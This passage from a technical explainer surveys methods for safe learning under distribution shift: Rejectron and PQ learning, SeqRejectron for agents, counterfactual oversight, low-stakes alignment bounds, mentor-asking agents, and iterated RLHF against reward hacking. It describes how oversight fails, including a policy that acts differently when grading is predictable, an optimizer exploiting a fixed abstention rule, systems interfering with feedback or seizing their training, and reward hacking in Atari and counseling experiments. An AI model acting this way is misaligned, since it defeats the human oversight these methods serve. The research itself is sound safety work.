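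A batch of new answers makes the problem manageable. Suppose it contains 100 answers, with 30 in the gap between the judged lengths of 410 and 420 words and two in each of 35 other gaps. The learner can abstain on the gap with 30 answers and call everything else unacceptable. The acceptable interval can't contain a judged length, so it lies within a single gap. The learner therefore makes at most two errors, because each of the other gaps holds only two answers. If ordinary lengths are spread evenly up to 1,000 words, abstaining between 410 and 420 words rejects only about 1% of ordinary answers.

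### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, does the same thing for any class of rules:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the judged cases.
2. Among the rules in the class that agree with h on every judged case, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most new cases still accepted.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every case on which they disagree and return to step 2.
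4. Otherwise stop, and use h to label the cases that remain.

In the length example, h classifies every answer as unacceptable. With ε at 2%, the first c classifies answers between 410 and 420 words as acceptable and disagrees with h on 30 of them, so the algorithm rejects the answers in that range. No remaining rule disagrees with h on more than two answers, so the algorithm stops.

Step 2 needs only ordinary training on an artificial dataset. The developer gives the judged cases h's labels, gives the accepted new cases the opposite of h's labels, and copies each judged case n + 1 times so that each one outweighs the whole batch. The classifier that makes the fewest errors on this dataset agrees with h on all the judged cases and disagrees with it on as many of the accepted new ones as possible.

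Errors are limited because the true rule f is always a candidate in step 2. If h were wrong on accepted cases that made up more than a share ε of the batch, f would disagree with h on those cases, and the algorithm could not stop yet.

Rejectron never rejects a judged case, because every c agrees with h on all of them. A simple rule that accepts all n judged cases will usually accept nearly all other cases from the same source. Rejectron's rejection rule is simple enough for this to apply because each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this limits abstentions to a share of about d/(nε) of ordinary cases.

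Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2 because an interval can include both, just one or neither of two points, but it can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

### Why the bound is √(d/n)

A smaller ε means fewer errors but more abstentions. The limits on the two, ε and d/(nε), are equal when ε is √(d/n), which is 0.01 for d = 2 and n = 20,000. When the new cases come from the same source as the judged ones, ordinary learning has an error of order d/n, or 0.0001. With logarithms and constants included, the limits guaranteed at 95% confidence are about 5.5% each for errors and abstentions with Rejectron, and about 0.2% for errors with ordinary learning.

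Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on √(d/n) for every class, even with unlimited unlabeled cases. Kalai and Kanade trace the difficulty to cases that are rare in P but common in Q.

For example, suppose 1% of ordinary cases belong to 100 equally common rare kinds, and every new case belongs to one of these kinds. At most one kind is unacceptable, so the VC dimension is 1. After 10,000 judgments, people will have seen about 63 of the kinds. If the unacceptable kind is among the other 37, the learner can't tell which it is. Abstaining on all 37 rejects 0.37% of ordinary cases, and accepting them all mislabels 1% of the new cases. Both figures are close to √(1/10,000), or 1%, and far above 1/10,000, or 0.01%.

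### Abstentions on new cases

The definition limits abstentions on ordinary cases because no such limit is possible for new cases in general. If the judged cases are all alike and the new ones have nothing in common with them, every label would be a guess, so the learner should abstain on the whole batch.

The amount of abstention can still be related to how different the sources are:

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\notin S]\le\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]+|P-Q|_{TV}.$$

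The last term is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probability of any set of cases under P and its probability under Q. Suppose 30% of the new cases are of a kind that never occurs under P, and the rest are distributed like ordinary cases. The distance is then 0.3, so a learner that rejects 1% of ordinary cases rejects at most 31% of the new ones.

This estimate can be far too high if the sources overlap but have different proportions. A second bound covers cases that are at most Λ times as common in Q as in P. The share of new cases that are of this kind and rejected is at most Λ times the learner's rejection rate on ordinary cases. If Λ is 5 and the learner rejects 1% of ordinary cases, that share is at most 5%. Good coverage therefore still helps by limiting how often the learner has to abstain.

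### An adversary who has seen the classifier

In PQ learning, the choice of Q can't depend on h, but Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger theorem that allows this. An adversary knows the judged cases, h, the true rule and the learner's algorithm, and can replace as many cases as it likes in an ordinary batch. The learner then chooses S after seeing the altered batch. The errors on the altered batch and the abstentions on the original batch are both still at most of order √(d/n).

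The learner has to choose S after the adversary has chosen the batch. Otherwise, the adversary could find a single case that S accepts and h gets wrong, and fill the batch with copies of it. Rejectron can handle this attack because the copies make a disagreement over that case large enough to detect.

The researchers tried a version of this attack on images of eight lowercase letters. The adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and submitted 3,000 near-copies of it, each with one pixel slightly changed. The copies made up half the test images. In a second test, half the images were capital letters. SelectiveNet, a leading method at the time, decides where to abstain without seeing the test images. Its error rate was only 0.81% in the test with capitals, but it failed on the copies.

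A much simpler variant of Rejectron did well in both tests. It trained a second classifier to distinguish the test images from the training images and rejected images that were clearly from the test set. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on the test images and rarely abstained on ordinary letters. It uses no labels to decide where to abstain, so a developer could add it to any classifier. But it can reject unfamiliar cases that h would have labeled correctly.

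### Putting a price on abstention

Kalai and Kanade replace the two separate limits with a single loss, which adds a penalty of 1 for each error and a fixed penalty α for each abstention. Their method considers every rule in the class that fits the judged cases and chooses abstentions to minimize the loss under whichever of those rules makes it largest. The method can calculate this worst-case loss exactly because the loss depends only on the judged cases, the batch and the class.

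For the batch of 100 answers with one crowded gap, the best option depends on the price. The table shows the worst-case total cost of three options.

| Price of an abstention | Never abstain | Abstain on the crowded gap | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 30 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 30.5 | 95 |

If each abstention counts as 0.20 of an error, abstaining on all 30 answers in the crowded gap adds 30 × 0.20 = 6 to the loss. With at most two errors elsewhere, the worst case is 8. If the learner instead abstains on each of those answers with probability 28/30, the worst case falls slightly, to 7.6.

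For a class with VC dimension d, the expected cost per case is at most

$$\alpha\,|P-Q|_{TV}+\frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}.$$

With an abstention penalty of 0.1, a distance of 0.3, d = 2 and n = 20,000, the bound is 0.030 + 0.003, or about 0.033. A learner that could identify the new cases foreign to P, and abstained on exactly those, would have nearly the same guarantee.

The second term is of order d/n, although the PQ guarantee can't be better than √(d/n). The rates differ because the two guarantees count different abstentions. PQ learning counts abstentions on ordinary cases, and in the example with 100 rare kinds, abstaining on 37 kinds exceeds what the d/n rate allows. Kalai and Kanade count only abstentions in the batch. Abstaining on 37% of the batch adds 0.37α to the loss, which is within their bound because P and Q barely overlap and the first term is therefore almost α.

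They also show that abstaining can be worse than predicting when the proportions of cases change moderately. If Q contains only half of the cases in P, each twice as common, the total variation distance between P and Q is 0.5. But h's error rate on Q is at most twice its rate on P, so if h is accurate, never abstaining is better. A sharper version of their bound accounts for this.

The paper extends the method to linear regression, which is closer to a reward model because the labels are numbers and may be noisy. Error is measured by the squared difference between the predicted and true scores. The first term of the bound is unchanged, and the second is of order 1/√n, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The method runs in polynomial time for linear rewards, but Kalai and Kanade don't know of an efficient version for other kinds of regression.

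### Iterative Chow filtering

Rejectron needs to find the best-fitting rule in a class, even for an artificial dataset that no rule fits well. This is computationally hard for many simple classes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first PQ learners that stay efficient in theory as the number of features grows, for classes such as linear classifiers and decision trees. Their efficiency depends on the assumption that the judged cases follow a convenient distribution, such as the normal distribution.

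Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, extend this to more complex rules. After training a classifier on the judged cases, their method first rejects new cases with extreme feature values. It then repeats the following steps, looking separately at the cases the classifier labels "yes" and those it labels "no":

1. Search for a polynomial in the features that is close to zero on average over the judged cases but large on average over the accepted new cases.
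2. Find a threshold such that values beyond it are at least R times as common among the accepted new cases as among the judged ones.
3. Reject every case beyond the threshold.

The method stops when no such polynomial is left. Suppose R is 10, and values beyond the threshold occur in 20% of the new cases and 1% of the judged ones. Rejecting the cases with those values removes 20% of the new cases and 1% of ordinary cases. Since the method can remove at most 100% of the new cases, it rejects at most about 1/R, or 10%, of ordinary cases in total.

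The averages in step 1 are related to Chow parameters, which are averages of products of features over the cases that a classifier labels "yes". The 2024 method compared the new and judged cases without using the classifier's labels. Using the labels lets Chandrasekaran and colleagues weaken a technical requirement. Both methods need each rule in the class to lie between two simple polynomials. The earlier method needed the average squared gap between the polynomials to be small on the judged distribution, while the new one needs only the average gap to be small.

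This greatly reduces the running time for some classes, such as rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or ..." with s groups of conditions on d yes-or-no features. The previous running time was about d raised to a power that grows like √s. The new power grows like (log s)², the first such result to come close to what ordinary learning can achieve for these rules.

The results are entirely theoretical, and they assume that polynomials rarely take extreme values on inputs drawn from the judged distribution. Uniform random bits and normally distributed features satisfy this condition, but a developer would have to check whether a language model's internal features do.

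The bound on errors also increases quickly if no rule fits the judgments exactly. Suppose the trained classifier and the best rule in the class are each wrong on 1% of the judged cases. With R = 10, the bound on errors among the new cases is 10 × (1% + 1%), or 20%, plus the best rule's error rate on those cases. A smaller R would lower this bound but allow more abstentions on ordinary cases.

### Agents that act over time

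A classifier can abstain on one case and go on to the next. When an agent makes a mistake, it may end up in situations that no demonstration covers, so it has to stop before that happens. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts Rejectron to this problem.

The SeqRejectron algorithm learns by imitating an expert. It gets recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations the expert went through in a new environment. For example, a company might have detailed steering data from its own cars in one city and only dashcam videos from another.

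The agent should do about as well as the expert in the new environment up to the point where it stops. An agent could meet this requirement by always stopping, so it should also rarely stop in the training environment.

For policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, SeqRejectron works as follows:

1. Collect the version space, which contains every policy in the class that reproduces all the recorded actions.
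2. Choose any policy from the version space as the base policy.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small set of validator policies from the version space.
4. Follow the base policy while every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

"Get the coin" and "go right" fit the CoinRun agent's training levels equally well, so both would be in an imitator's version space. If the base policy were "go right" and a validator were "get the coin", the agent would stop where the two called for different actions instead of running past the coin.

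This depends on choosing good validators without knowing the expert's policy. Suppose the learner draws 19 validators and one challenger at random from the same distribution of policies. On any recording, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base policy, so the challenger disagrees before all the validators at most 5% of the time. Goel and colleagues use the minimax theorem from game theory to extend this from a random challenger to every policy in the version space, including the expert's. They show that the learner can draw small sets of validators so that, in all but a small share of the recordings, some validator disagrees with the base policy no later than the expert does.

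This argument works equally well for tasks of any length. Running Rejectron separately at each of H steps would take about H² times as many recordings, or 10,000 times as many for 100 steps, because the errors at all the steps would have to add up to a small total. With SeqRejectron, both the chance of stopping in the training environment and the extra cost in the new one shrink like √(log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of recordings from each environment. The extra cost is measured as a fraction of the largest possible total cost.

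The sample size is therefore independent of the number of steps if two conditions hold. First, the total cost of a task must not grow with its length, as when the only cost is for a single failure at the end. Second, the same policy must apply at every step, as when one neural network controls the whole task. If a separate policy were learned for each step, log|Π| would grow with the number of steps.

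Language models choose their outputs at random, so two models can differ slightly at every step without a clear disagreement. For such policies, the agent keeps a running total of the distance between the base policy's action probabilities and each validator's, and stops when any total passes a threshold. This takes more data, since the number of demonstrations needed for an error of ε must grow at least like 1/ε³, instead of 1/ε² for deterministic policies. Goel and colleagues also don't know an efficient way to choose the validators in this case.

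One experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a lunar landing simulator. The training environment had no wind, while the new one had wind from one side and a stronger push at the start. The learner had 30 recordings from each environment and used three validators. With a suitable threshold, it almost never stopped in the calm environment over 20 trials but often did in the windy one. Adding validators made it stop more often at first but soon made little difference. Because the validators were chosen with a heuristic instead of the method in the theory, the results support the general approach more than the guarantee.

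SeqRejectron also needs recordings of an expert acting competently in the new environment. These wouldn't exist for an AI agent doing a kind of work that nobody has done before. If the expert's policy isn't in the policy class, the guarantee weakens with the square root of the mismatch. For example, if the best policy in the class departs from the expert's in 1% of tasks, both bounds gain a term of order 10%.

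### An optimizer as an adversary

None of these papers compares an optimizer with the adversary in the 2020 theorem, so the comparison here is an inference from their results.

An optimizer that maximizes a reward model's score chooses cases after the model is trained, and it often selects cases the model scores wrongly. In the earlier best-of-N example, a worthless kind of answer made up 0.1% of the reference policy's outputs but 63% of the selected answers when N was 1,000. A batch of 1,000 selected answers would contain about 630 worthless ones, much like the adversary's batch of near-copies.

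Suppose the reward model only has to label answers acceptable or unacceptable, and some other rule in the class fits all the judgments but labels those 630 answers unacceptable. Rejectron would find this disagreement, or a larger one, and keep rejecting cases until few errors were left. Rejecting the worthless kind would mean rejecting only 0.1% of ordinary answers. Because Rejectron searches for a rule that disagrees with the reward model, it could catch an error that an ensemble of reward models would miss if all its members happened to make it.

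The theorem's guarantee holds however hostile the adversary is, so it also covers an optimizer that only looks for high scores. Such an optimizer mostly finds overrated cases, so a developer might need to search only for rules that give the selected cases lower scores, which should reduce abstentions.

To use this, a developer would have to fix the reward model, run the optimizer, collect a batch of its outputs, and only then decide where to abstain. The guarantee holds even if the optimizer can predict how the learner will respond to any batch. But if the developer decides where to abstain first and then optimizes against that decision, the optimizer can search for an accepted error and repeat it. A fixed abstention rule added to the reward during training would have this weakness, so the developer would have to update the rule as the policy's outputs changed.

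### What the theory assumes about human judgments

The guarantees depend on a fixed labeling rule from a known class. Comparisons fit the yes-or-no format fairly well, since people judge whether the first response is better. With a linear reward, a linear classifier on the difference between the two responses' features decides each comparison. With 4,000 features, its VC dimension is about 4,000. Reducing √(d/n) to 1% would then take about 40 million comparisons, even ignoring the logarithms, whereas the interval example needed only 20,000 judgments.

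A larger class, which assumes less structure, also leads to more abstention. In the accuracy and length example, all the linear rewards that fit the ratings give (20, 20) the same score, so a learner limited to linear rewards could accept that answer even though nobody has judged anything nearly as long. Those rewards disagree about (0, 10), so the learner would abstain on it if enough new answers were like that one. If the class instead contains every function a large neural network can represent, some function will fit all the judgments and contradict h on every new case, so Rejectron would reject the whole batch.

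Human judgments are also inconsistent. Goldwasser and colleagues show that more judged cases can compensate for random labeling errors if each label is more likely to be right than wrong. The problem is harder if no rule in the class matches what people want. If the best rule is wrong about a share η of the cases in both P and Q, no method can guarantee to keep both the error rate on new cases and the abstention rate on ordinary cases below √(η/8). If η is 2%, this limit is 5%. The theory doesn't cover situations where the correct label changes, such as when users in a new country prefer a different style of answer.

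The guarantee treats all errors alike. An error rate of 1% might be fine if the errors are slightly dull answers, but not if they are dangerous medical advice.

### Batches and the cost of stopping

A chatbot has to answer each prompt as it arrives, before it sees later ones. Kalai and Kanade describe a partial solution in which the learner decides each new case as part of a batch with earlier ones. If all the cases come from the same distribution, the expected loss is the same as for a full batch. This may not hold if the policy is still training or users are changing their behavior in response to it.

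A developer can also check a batch afterward. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an image filter could label pictures immediately and then review them once a day, flagging the ones it should have rejected. This works if someone can still remove a picture the next day, but it doesn't help with an action that can't be undone.

Unlike a classifier, which simply gives no label when it abstains, a policy that abstains still has consequences. A chatbot that declines to answer may leave someone without urgent help, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. Kalai and Kanade's fixed penalty for abstaining can't represent this, because the harm from stopping depends on where the system stops. The closer that harm is to the harm from an error, the less abstaining helps.

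Refusals to predict may also fall mostly on particular groups. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where the training data leave people out, as with commercial systems that judged gender from photographs and were much less accurate for people with dark skin. A PQ learner might avoid such errors by refusing to serve the people least represented in its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more representative data instead, even if it costs more.

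For agents, Goel and colleagues analyze an alternative in which the expert takes over when the agent stops. They compare the cost of the whole task with the cost if the expert had done it alone. The agent is therefore accountable for the state it hands over, and can't do well by stopping just before a crash that the expert can no longer prevent. This guarantee assumes that an expert is always ready to take over.

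## Collecting judgments where the system is used

Abstaining does not make unfamiliar cases any more familiar to a system. If people can judge those cases, developers can instead collect their judgments while the system is in use. But a deployed system may make millions of decisions, and people can review only a few of them.

### Judging a random sample afterward

Paul Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* proposes using a few human judgments to guide many decisions. Each time the system needs feedback on a decision, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, such as 0.001%. If the coin comes up heads, a person reviews the decision, possibly long after the system has acted. Either way, the system bases its decision on a prediction of the feedback the person would give if the coin came up heads. Christiano calls this counterfactual oversight because the system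 is usually guided by feedback that nobody ends up giving.

A system that buys any asset whose price it expects to rise might buy one that a court is about to freeze, or one that is unethical to own. If the system can predict a reviewer's objections, it can avoid both purchases even though nobody wrote a rule against them. The reviewer can spend hours on a decision that the system made in a second, and one reviewer can judge decisions from many systems.

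The predicted feedback is a learned objective, so the system still extrapolates, but the judged cases come from its actual use. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes the method as ordinary supervised learning in which people label a random subset of the system's real cases and training never stops. The cases to label are chosen after the system has decided them.

If the system can't predict that choice, the judged decisions differ from the others only by chance. Let q be the probability of judging a decision, $\ell_t$ the error in decision t, and $J_t$ a number that is 1 if people judge the decision and 0 if they don't. Then

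$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \frac{J_t\,\ell_t}{q}\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \ell_t\Big].$$

If people judge 1% of decisions and find 20 errors, the best estimate of the total is therefore 2,000.

Collecting judgments where the system is used removes the coverage problem for the current policy. The judged cases have the same mix of prompts and outputs as the cases in use, so both coverage factors in the bound by Tang and colleagues equal 1 until further training changes the policy. It also prevents a policy that tracks its grader from behaving well only on graded decisions, because the policy can't predict which decisions will be graded.

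However, the guarantee concerns averages. If 300 of a million decisions are bad and people judge 1% of all decisions, there is a 5% chance that they see none of the bad ones. A single disastrous decision has a 99% chance of going unreviewed, and any review would come after the damage. If people judged only 0.001% of decisions, they would judge about ten in a million, and they would have a 90% chance of seeing no errors from a system that was wrong 1% of the time. Christiano expected sophisticated systems to need few direct judgments because they could learn what people want from other sources. For example, someone told to be careful with some boxes can predict that people would object to dropping them.

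The sampling also has to be unpredictable. If people review only weekday decisions, the system can learn to act differently at weekends. Developers would need to avoid such patterns, though Christiano doubts they will ever need cryptographic random numbers to do so.

Random review does not correct the reviewers' own mistakes. It also does not stop a system that is motivated to exclude people, since such a system could interfere with the feedback. Christiano says that any successful form of oversight must make this interference impossible or, more likely, ensure that the system has no motive for it.

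### When later correction is enough

In 2021, Christiano set out conditions under which it should be enough to judge decisions after the system makes them. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so people care only about average behavior over a long time. When new kinds of cases appear, the system may handle them badly for a while, but people judge some of them and training corrects the behavior before much harm accumulates.

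The goal is for the system's total value to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than a constant times

$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T}.$$

An aligned system here is one that acts as people intend. The symbols have these meanings:

- T is the number of decisions.
- ρ is the most that a single decision can change the expected total value, assuming aligned behavior at every later decision.
- k is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. Developers must be able to train on everything up to decision t before the system makes decision t + k.

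The table uses ρ = 0.001 and k = 100 and ignores the constant.

| Decisions | Bound on the loss | Largest possible loss (ρT) | Bound as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 million | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

The share is k/√T, so the bound is useful only after more than k² decisions. Reducing the delay to 10 decisions would cut every bound in the table to a tenth.

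To derive the bound, let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total value if the system gives output y at decision t and behaves as an aligned system from then on. Write $y_t$ for the system's actual output and $y_t^*$ for the aligned system's. Giving $y_t$ and then behaving well is the same course of events as arriving at decision t + 1 and behaving well from there, so $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)=U_t(y_t)$. The total loss is then a sum of losses from single decisions:

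$$U_1(y_1^*)-U_T(y_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big].$$

Suppose an aligned system would achieve a value of 10 over three decisions. The first output lowers the achievable value to 9.6, the second leaves it unchanged, and the third lowers it to 9.5. The losses of 0.4, 0 and 0.1 add up to 0.5. Each loss already includes all the later consequences of that output.

Learning theory has a standard bound for such sums. Suppose that after each decision, training moves the weights w a small step η against the gradient $g_t$ of the loss. If the loss is convex, meaning its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points, then for any better weights w*,

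$$\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(w^*)\le g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*).$$

Whenever the current weights do worse than w*, a small enough step therefore brings them closer to w*. Summed over T steps of size η, the total loss exceeds that of w* by at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, where D is the initial distance from w* and G is the largest gradient norm. The best step size makes this bound DG√T. Since gradients grow in proportion to ρ, the bound grows like ρ√T, and the delay multiplies it by k.

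Neural networks don't have convex losses. For example, a network that multiplies two weights, a and b, and should output 1 has the loss (ab − 1)². If both weights are 0, the gradient is also 0, so training never moves them, even though the loss could fall from 1 to 0.

Christiano acknowledges this gap. He argues that the right comparison is with the best model that training can find, and that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. This argument is reasonable but not a proof. The arithmetic model that Soubki and colleagues trained shows that training can miss the intended rule even when many judged cases favor it.

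The derivation also assumes that people can calculate $U_t$ exactly. In practice, they may not learn for years whether a decision was good, so Christiano settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation. He points out that low stakes don't imply low risk, because AI could do enormous damage through thousands of small changes that people can't understand. Judging a random sample of those changes wouldn't help.

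An irreversible action makes ρ large. If one decision could destroy all 1,000 units of value in the million-decision example, ρ would be 1,000 instead of 0.001, and the bound would be 100 million, which is too large to rule anything out. Some actions would also invalidate k. For example, if a system seized control of its own training, people could not correct it however long they waited.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

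If an action is irreversible, the judgment has to come before it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't tell which is which without trying one, and it can't undo the choice. The solution the paper studies is to ask a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe.

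Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that decides for itself when to ask. It has a set of world-models, which predict observations and rewards, and a probability for each. At every step, it does the following:

1. Keep the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds β.
2. Find the policy whose expected reward is best in the worst case among those models.
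3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculate how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. Let the real mentor choose the action if the result exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

Suppose one world-model has a 97% probability and another has 3%. A new action is worth 0.9 in the first and 0 in the second, while a familiar action is worth 0.6 in both. If β is 0.95, the agent considers only the first model and prefers the new action. If β is 0.99, it considers both and prefers the familiar one.

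Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can also do better. If the mentor picks between two actions by flipping a fair coin and one action gives twice the reward, the agent learns to pick that one more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least

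$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Here $w(\mu_E)$ is the initial probability of a world-model that matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can make this model less likely relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set the agent considers, so every plan that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or lets the mentor decide. If $w(\mu_E)$ is 1%, a β of 0.9999 limits the risk to 1%.

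The developers don't have to describe E or even recognize it, which is valuable when nobody has foreseen the system's worst failures. But the theorem applies to useful events as well as harmful ones, so a very pessimistic agent would leave many beneficial events for its mentor to cause first. The guarantee also doesn't help if the mentor causes the accident.

The proofs also assume that the true world is among the agent's world-models and the mentor's real policy is among its mentor-models. Any set of models broad enough to make this plausible is too large to compute with, and each model in it would probably start with a probability far below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which would raise the true model's probability. Their results on performance and on asking the mentor hold only in the long run, with no figure for how many steps that takes.

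### Asking about unfamiliar cases

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces reasoning about whole worlds with a measure of similarity between cases. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it the right action. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent never observes it. The goal is a high product of payoffs, because the agent has to survive every step. If it has a 99.9% chance of surviving each step, it has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

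Their main assumption is local generalization. If the mentor's action for one input is safe, using it for a similar input costs at most L times the distance between the inputs:

$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Here μ is the payoff and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The assumption can fail if the measure of distance misses something important. For example, two instructions to a nurse may be close by that measure because they differ only by the word "not", even though they have opposite meanings.

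Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks about a vanishing share of inputs, its chance of catastrophe can approach 100%, even with a perfectly safe mentor. Their construction divides the inputs into many small sections, each with one safe action and one slightly dangerous action. Knowing which action is safe in one section gives no information about the others.

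Suppose L = 1, the agent makes a million decisions, and the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into 10,000 equal sections. If questions cover 1,000 of them, the agent has to guess in the other 9,000 and is wrong there about half the time. A wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all million decisions is about 1 in 77,000.

Learning becomes possible if the inputs are not too concentrated and the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough, for example one with a finite VC dimension. The agent gives a weight to each policy in an approximation of that class and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. With a fixed probability it asks the mentor instead, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks when the mentor has not already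 answered with the action the policy proposes for a similar enough input, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

The agent's extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor's shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, where $T$ is the number of decisions and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. The number of questions grows roughly like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. The table shows these rates for a million decisions, leaving out constants and logarithms.

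| Dimensions | Extra chance of catastrophe | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 6% | 250,000 |
| 10 | 52% | 720,000 |

With ten dimensions, the share of decisions on which the agent has to ask a question would fall to 10% only after about 10⁴² decisions. A language model's internal features have thousands of dimensions. The theorem shows that an agent can learn to avoid catastrophe with less and less help, but it doesn't show that this would be practical for a language model.

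The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn high rewards in a world with irreversible actions and infinitely many situations. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows their own path. Many earlier guarantees compared the two only from the situations the agent had reached, so an agent that had trapped itself in a bad situation could still count as doing well. The average loss per decision still shrinks only at the rate $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$.

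Both guarantees are relative to the mentor, and both require a mentor who can answer before the agent acts. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI in applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. Unlike a random review, a question takes up the mentor's time at the moment of decision, so the mentor cannot deliberate for long about urgent choices.

### Frozen and updated reward models

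When mistakes would do little harm, developers can let the policy make them and then update the reward model. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) showed how much this can matter in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, where they trained agents to play nine video games without access to the score. The agents first imitated an expert's recordings, then learned from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most experiments, a program with access to the score made the comparisons, and it kept comparing new clips as the agents improved.

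The researchers then froze the reward model from their best run on each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. No new agent did significantly better than the original ones, even though a fully trained reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward rose sharply while their score collapsed.

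When the reward model was continually updated, an annotator could mark an exploit as bad as soon as it became common. Scores still dipped at times, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. Human annotators also caused problems. In some games, they favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the agent ended up repeating useless movements.

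### Repeated retraining

Language-model developers often train in rounds, in which they collect judgments of the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million.

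In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth.

Starting each new policy from the original one was the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, even with newer reward models. This complicates the low-stakes argument, which relies on further training to correct bad behavior, because developers may have to return to an earlier version of the policy rather than just keep training the current one.

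Correcting known exploits may also lead to new ones. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to reply to patients as a counselor would. The reward model's scores kept rising, but quality on an outside benchmark peaked and then declined, and about 60% of replies came to begin with "Okay". To the original 30,000 comparisons, the researchers added about 15,000 that targeted the exploits they had found, then retrained the reward model. The policy trained with the new reward model hacked it too, mostly in different ways. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons was nearly the same before and after retraining (78.48% and 78.61%), and it did not predict the hacking in either round.

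An alternative is to update the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent outputs and looks for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to reward. It can add one penalty at a time, and a second language model applies the current penalties to every output. Late in training, the benchmark score was 3.84 with this method and 3.39 without it.

This is good evidence that one round of repairs may not last, but weaker evidence about human judgment, because the researchers built the 15,000 comparisons from the penalties and the old reward model's scores without having anyone judge the outputs again. Human reviewers might have noticed problems that the language model missed.

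*EvoRS* (2026) similarly revises the scoring system when the current policy's outputs expose a failure. In a role-playing test, a small language model scored 64.5 before training, 62.0 after training with an existing rubric-based method, and 66.4 after training with the revised scoring.

Updating a reward model doesn't necessarily add outside information. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores to sort the policy's new responses into good and bad, then trains the reward model on the sorted responses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that if a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other without outside grounding, both can settle on the same shortcuts. A random sample of human judgments would provide that grounding.

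### Getting more from each judgment

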